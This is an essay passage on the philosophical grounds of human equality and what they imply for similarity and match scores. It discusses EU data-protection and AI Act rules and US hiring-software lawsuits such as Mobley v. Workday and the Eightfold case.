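In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls bases equal standing on a *range property*, one that things have equally if they fall anywhere within a certain range. For example, all points inside a circle are equally inside it, even though some are nearer the centre. In his view, the property that matters for justice is having at least a minimum capacity to form a conception of a good life and to act from a sense of justice. Anyone who meets the minimum has full standing, however much their abilities differ above it.

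Arneson objects that Rawls gives no good reason to ignore differences above the minimum. He has the same worry about theories that follow Immanuel Kant in giving all rational agents equal standing. He argues that, on the face of it, such a theory resembles one that makes everyone over six feet tall a first-class citizen because tall is better than short. If height matters, why shouldn't people who are seven feet tall rank higher still? A wide grey area looks less arbitrary than a sharp line, but it doesn't explain why differences above it should have no effect on standing.

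A capacity that people either have or lack would avoid the problem, since nobody could have more of it than anyone else. Lipshitz describes this in *Binary Properties as the Basis of Equality* as a promising strategy that sceptics have challenged. One sceptic, Arneson, imagines a being that sets itself a goal three times in its life, once a decade, and the goal is always lunch. It has the capacity to set goals, but that alone would hardly make it a person. We value the ability to choose sensible goals and weigh complex reasons, which comes in degrees.

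Ian Carter tries to supply the reason Rawls left out. In "Respect and the Basis of Equality" (2011), he argues that respecting people includes declining to assess their capacities as agents once they have reached the minimum, which he calls *opacity respect*. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, adds that people can focus on the range property for moral reasons without denying that the underlying capacities vary. This explains why someone who already values opacity respect should ignore the differences, but it is less likely to persuade someone who thinks greater capacities deserve greater respect.

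Other philosophers base equality on something else. Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, rejects the argument that differences above the threshold are mere contingencies and grounds equality in a fitting attitude towards people. Singer himself gives equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. This requires no line between persons and others, but it means that a rat's toothache counts as much as an equally painful toothache in a child.

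Arneson calls the results of his search disappointing and considers a more practical defence of equality. Even if differences in rational capacity mattered morally, attempts to sort people by them would be highly unreliable, because the relevant traits have many dimensions, one performance may not reflect a person's ability, and prejudice distorts judgement. This is a strong reason not to use a similarity score to assign rights. But Arneson doubts that this unreliability fully explains equality, because we also think people should have equal rights when nobody disputes that one is less intelligent than another.

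Philosophers have no agreed explanation of why people are equal. That disagreement doesn't support using a similarity score to establish standing, because capacity theories concern how much of a capacity somebody has, or whether they have enough, rather than how similar they are to someone else. Suppose a reference person is at 7 on some scale of reasoning ability. People at 4 and 10 are equally similar to that person. A theory that grants more standing for more ability would rank the person at 10 above the person at 4, while a range-property theory, which gives equal standing to everyone who meets a minimum, would treat all three as equals if the minimum were 3.

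Ranking groups needs a further justification, because a group's average is not a capacity of any of its members. Anyone who wants to rank people or groups must still explain which capacities count and why having more of them brings more standing, even though equality is hard to justify.

### Must institutions rank people anyway?

A hospital with three nursing posts and 40 applicants has to turn most of them away. If it refused to compare them, it would have to choose by lottery, queue or favouritism, and patients might suffer if it hired nurses who couldn't calculate a dose. Any acceptable theory of equality has to allow this kind of selection.

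Critics say Carter's theory fails this test because opacity respect would rule out everyday assessments of other people's abilities. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, Carter (2019) replies by distinguishing two versions of opacity respect. The first requires it only between the state and its citizens. The second also requires it of individuals, but only for the basic capacities that make someone an agent. The state must overlook certain further capacities as well. Under either version, one nurse could privately judge another's skill at calculating doses without grading her as a moral agent.

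Williams adds a further limit, that the reason for a distribution must suit the thing being distributed. The proper ground for medical care is ill health, so a clinic that served patients in order of their similarity to its most profitable ones would be ranking them for the wrong reason. Williams also argues that we owe people an effort to see the world, including the labels others put on them, from their own point of view. A hospital that lets job applicants explain a career gap makes some of that effort.

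The need to rank people for a nursing post justifies a ranking for that post, but not a landlord's or welfare office's later use of the same score. When many institutions reuse one score, a judgement about a single task starts to work like a general rank, even if nobody has claimed that it measures worth.

### Why health, genetic and biometric data raise the stakes

Similarity scores can expose sensitive facts that nobody recorded. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, describes a lawsuit against Workday, a company that sells recruiting software. One applicant, who has asthma and has had cancer, alleges that screening tools can infer health conditions from employment gaps and patterns of medical leave.

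Inferring past illness from a gap in someone's work history can do harm whether the inference is right or wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants have had a serious illness, and 60% of them have a long gap, compared with 10% of the others. Then 30 of the people with a gap were ill and 95 were not. A gap raises the chance of past illness from 5% to 24%, so a model trained to avoid absences might well give gaps weight. But 76% of the people it marks down for a gap were never seriously ill.

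Genetic data also reveal facts about relatives. If a parent carries the variant that causes Huntington's disease, each child has a 50% chance of inheriting it, so a score based on the parent's record affects a child who never gave a sample. After a leak, people can change a password but not their genes or face.

Errors in an embedding are hard to contest. An applicant who could prove that a date on her résumé is wrong can't show that the 812th number in her embedding should be lower, because nobody knows what that number stands for. She may also be unable to get evidence of how a system treats groups. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that a magistrate judge in the Workday case ruled in May 2026 that the company did not have to hand over its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's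 lawyers had curated them.

Organisations may also apply a group's average to its members. Suppose one ancestry group's average on some measure of health is half a standard deviation below another's, and both groups have normal distributions with the same spread. If you pick one person at random from each group, the person from the lower-scoring group will be healthier 36% of the time. An insurer that priced policies by the group average would charge the healthier person more in all those cases, and people can't leave their ancestry group to get a lower price.

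### What European law restricts

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The prohibition also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone uniquely, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The exceptions include explicit consent and some processing for employment, medicine and research.

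The EU's Court of Justice extended this protection to inferences in 2022, in case C-184/20. Lithuanian law required certain officials to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The declarations could name a spouse or partner, and readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from that name. The court held that publishing such a name counts as processing sensitive data. In the 2024 *Lindenapotheke* case, it treated customers' online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though a customer might have been buying for someone else.

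These rulings matter for learned representations because a system can process sensitive data even if its dataset has no column for it. But they don't ban every proxy. The court has not said how strong a statistical association must be before an ordinary attribute, such as a postcode, counts as revealing ethnic origin. Article 9 doesn't list sex or age, so a score that uses them is unlawful only if it breaks another law, such as one on equal treatment.

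Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies can still make such decisions if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

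A company doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22 by selling only a score and leaving the decision to its customer. After a bank refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA, the German credit agency that had supplied her score, argued that the decision was the bank's. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Agencies can still produce such scores under one of the exceptions, and Article 22 doesn't apply if the score plays only a minor part in a decision that a person really makes.

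In February 2025, the court explained what people may learn about such a decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data to reach its result. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. A company could instead explain how much the outcome would have changed with different personal data, such as two more years in the same job. The ruling doesn't entitle people to the algorithm itself. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. A company can explain a score clearly without showing that it chose good attributes.

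In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to clarify when companies may rely on automated decisions. The court's rulings interpret the original wording.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest to addressing standing directly. Since February 2025 it has prohibited some forms of *social scoring*, in which an AI system evaluates people or groups over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate to the behaviour, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. It covers private companies as well as governments. The Act also bans, with some exceptions, systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation.

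The Commission's guidelines on these bans, published in February 2025, are not binding on courts. In one of their examples of prohibited scoring, a life insurer sets premiums using spending data from a bank that are unrelated to eligibility for the policy. Under the guidelines, lawful evaluation for a specific purpose, such as a credit score based on relevant financial data, falls outside the ban. A hospital may therefore still rank nurses on their qualifications. The Act classes most hiring and credit-scoring systems as high-risk, so they are legal but regulated.

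### American lawsuits over match scores

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22, so applicants have relied on older laws. One of the tools at issue in the Workday case, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Derek Mobley, who brought the case, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. He and other applicants claim that the company's tools have a disparate impact on people aged 40 and over, and some also allege discrimination by race, sex or disability.

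Workers can bring a collective age claim only if they are "similarly situated", so the court itself had to decide who counts as similar. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, cites an appeals court's ruling that this means "not just any similarity between party plaintiffs" but one that matters to their claims. The applicants had different qualifications and had sought different jobs. Judge Rita Lin still allowed them to notify others and invite them to join, because the same system had allegedly scored or screened them all.

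In 2026 Judge Lin held that the federal age-discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, according to HR Dive. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists the order). In June she allowed claims under California law to proceed. Duane Morris explains that under California law a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination, so Workday could not escape the claims just by showing that its customers would not be liable.

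More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked the court to break up the group on 10 November 2026. The company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people, and that employers made the decisions. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. That would weaken the claim that the software caused the rejections, but only if the jobs and applicants were comparable. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged contained no ages. The court will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

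No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. American law doesn't forbid match scores, and even a score that disadvantages older applicants can be lawful if it rests on a reasonable factor other than age. Federal policy has shifted, with a June 2026 memo arguing that enforcing disparate-impact rules contradicts Title VII, the main law against employment discrimination by race and sex, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*. The memo can't repeal Title VII, and the age claim against Workday rests on a different statute. Some states are moving the other way. Connecticut employers may still use the software. But since October 2026 the state has barred them from citing their use of AI as a defence to discrimination claims, Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

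Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, another recruiting-software company, in January 2026. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that Eightfold collects sensitive and often inaccurate information about applicants without their knowledge and scores them from 0 to 5. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the company also labels applicants with terms such as "team player" and "introvert" before anyone reads their applications. According to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), the plaintiffs want the court to treat the match score as a "consumer report" under the 1970 Fair Credit Reporting Act.

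Eightfold disputes the claims and asked the court in April to dismiss the case, arguing that the law doesn't cover software that analyses information applicants provide for employers' internal use (summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). In October Mills still described the suit as a test of whether the law applies.

If the plaintiffs win, companies like Eightfold would have to follow rules on notice, access and the correction of errors. An applicant could have a wrong job title corrected, but the law would not stop the employer from ranking her or let her challenge the ideal candidate the software compared her with.

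### What a report of similarity scores should disclose

Most of these laws let whoever builds the score choose the description, so people who read the results need to know which one was used. Suppose a hospital ranks three nurses by how close their experience is to an ideal of 10 years. Petra has worked 9 years in the country's hospitals, Quinn has worked 6 years there and 4 abroad, and Rosa has worked 5 years there.

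The hospital should start by listing the attributes it used, with their units, weights and sources, and explaining how it filled in missing values. If it used an embedding, it should name the model, say which documents went into it and describe what the model was trained to treat as alike. It should define each attribute as well as name it, since "experience" could mean years on the national register or all years of nursing.

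It should also list known omissions, such as nursing done abroad, and whom each one affects. Applicants may be able to point out others.

The report should state the reference point and the reason for choosing it. "Similar to our current staff", "similar to the average applicant" and "similar to an ideal nurse" describe different rankings, and only the last is presented as a measure of quality. The hospital should also name the task it has tested the score for, so that a landlord or another employer can see that nobody has tested it for theirs.

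Results under other reasonable descriptions show how much of the ranking depends on these choices:

| Experience that counts | Ideal | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Years in the country's hospitals | 10 years | Petra, Quinn, Rosa |
| All years of nursing | 10 years | Quinn, Petra, Rosa |
| Years in the country's hospitals | 5 years | Rosa, Quinn, Petra |
| All years of nursing | 5 years | Rosa, Petra, Quinn |

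With an ideal of 10 years, Rosa comes last whichever way the hospital counts experience, but the order of Petra and Quinn depends on whether foreign work counts. With an ideal of 5 years, which might suit a junior post, Rosa comes first. The hospital should choose the alternatives before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could publish only those that support its preferred ranking.

Finally, the report should give error rates for each group at the cut-off the hospital uses, with the number of people behind each rate. It should report good nurses who were rejected separately from unsuitable ones who were accepted, and include combinations such as older women where there are enough people. If 2 of 20 good nurses in a small group were wrongly rejected, the observed rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%. To learn how rejected nurses would have performed, the hospital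 could hire a few qualified applicants without consulting the score, as Balancehero did with some of its loans, and publish the results.
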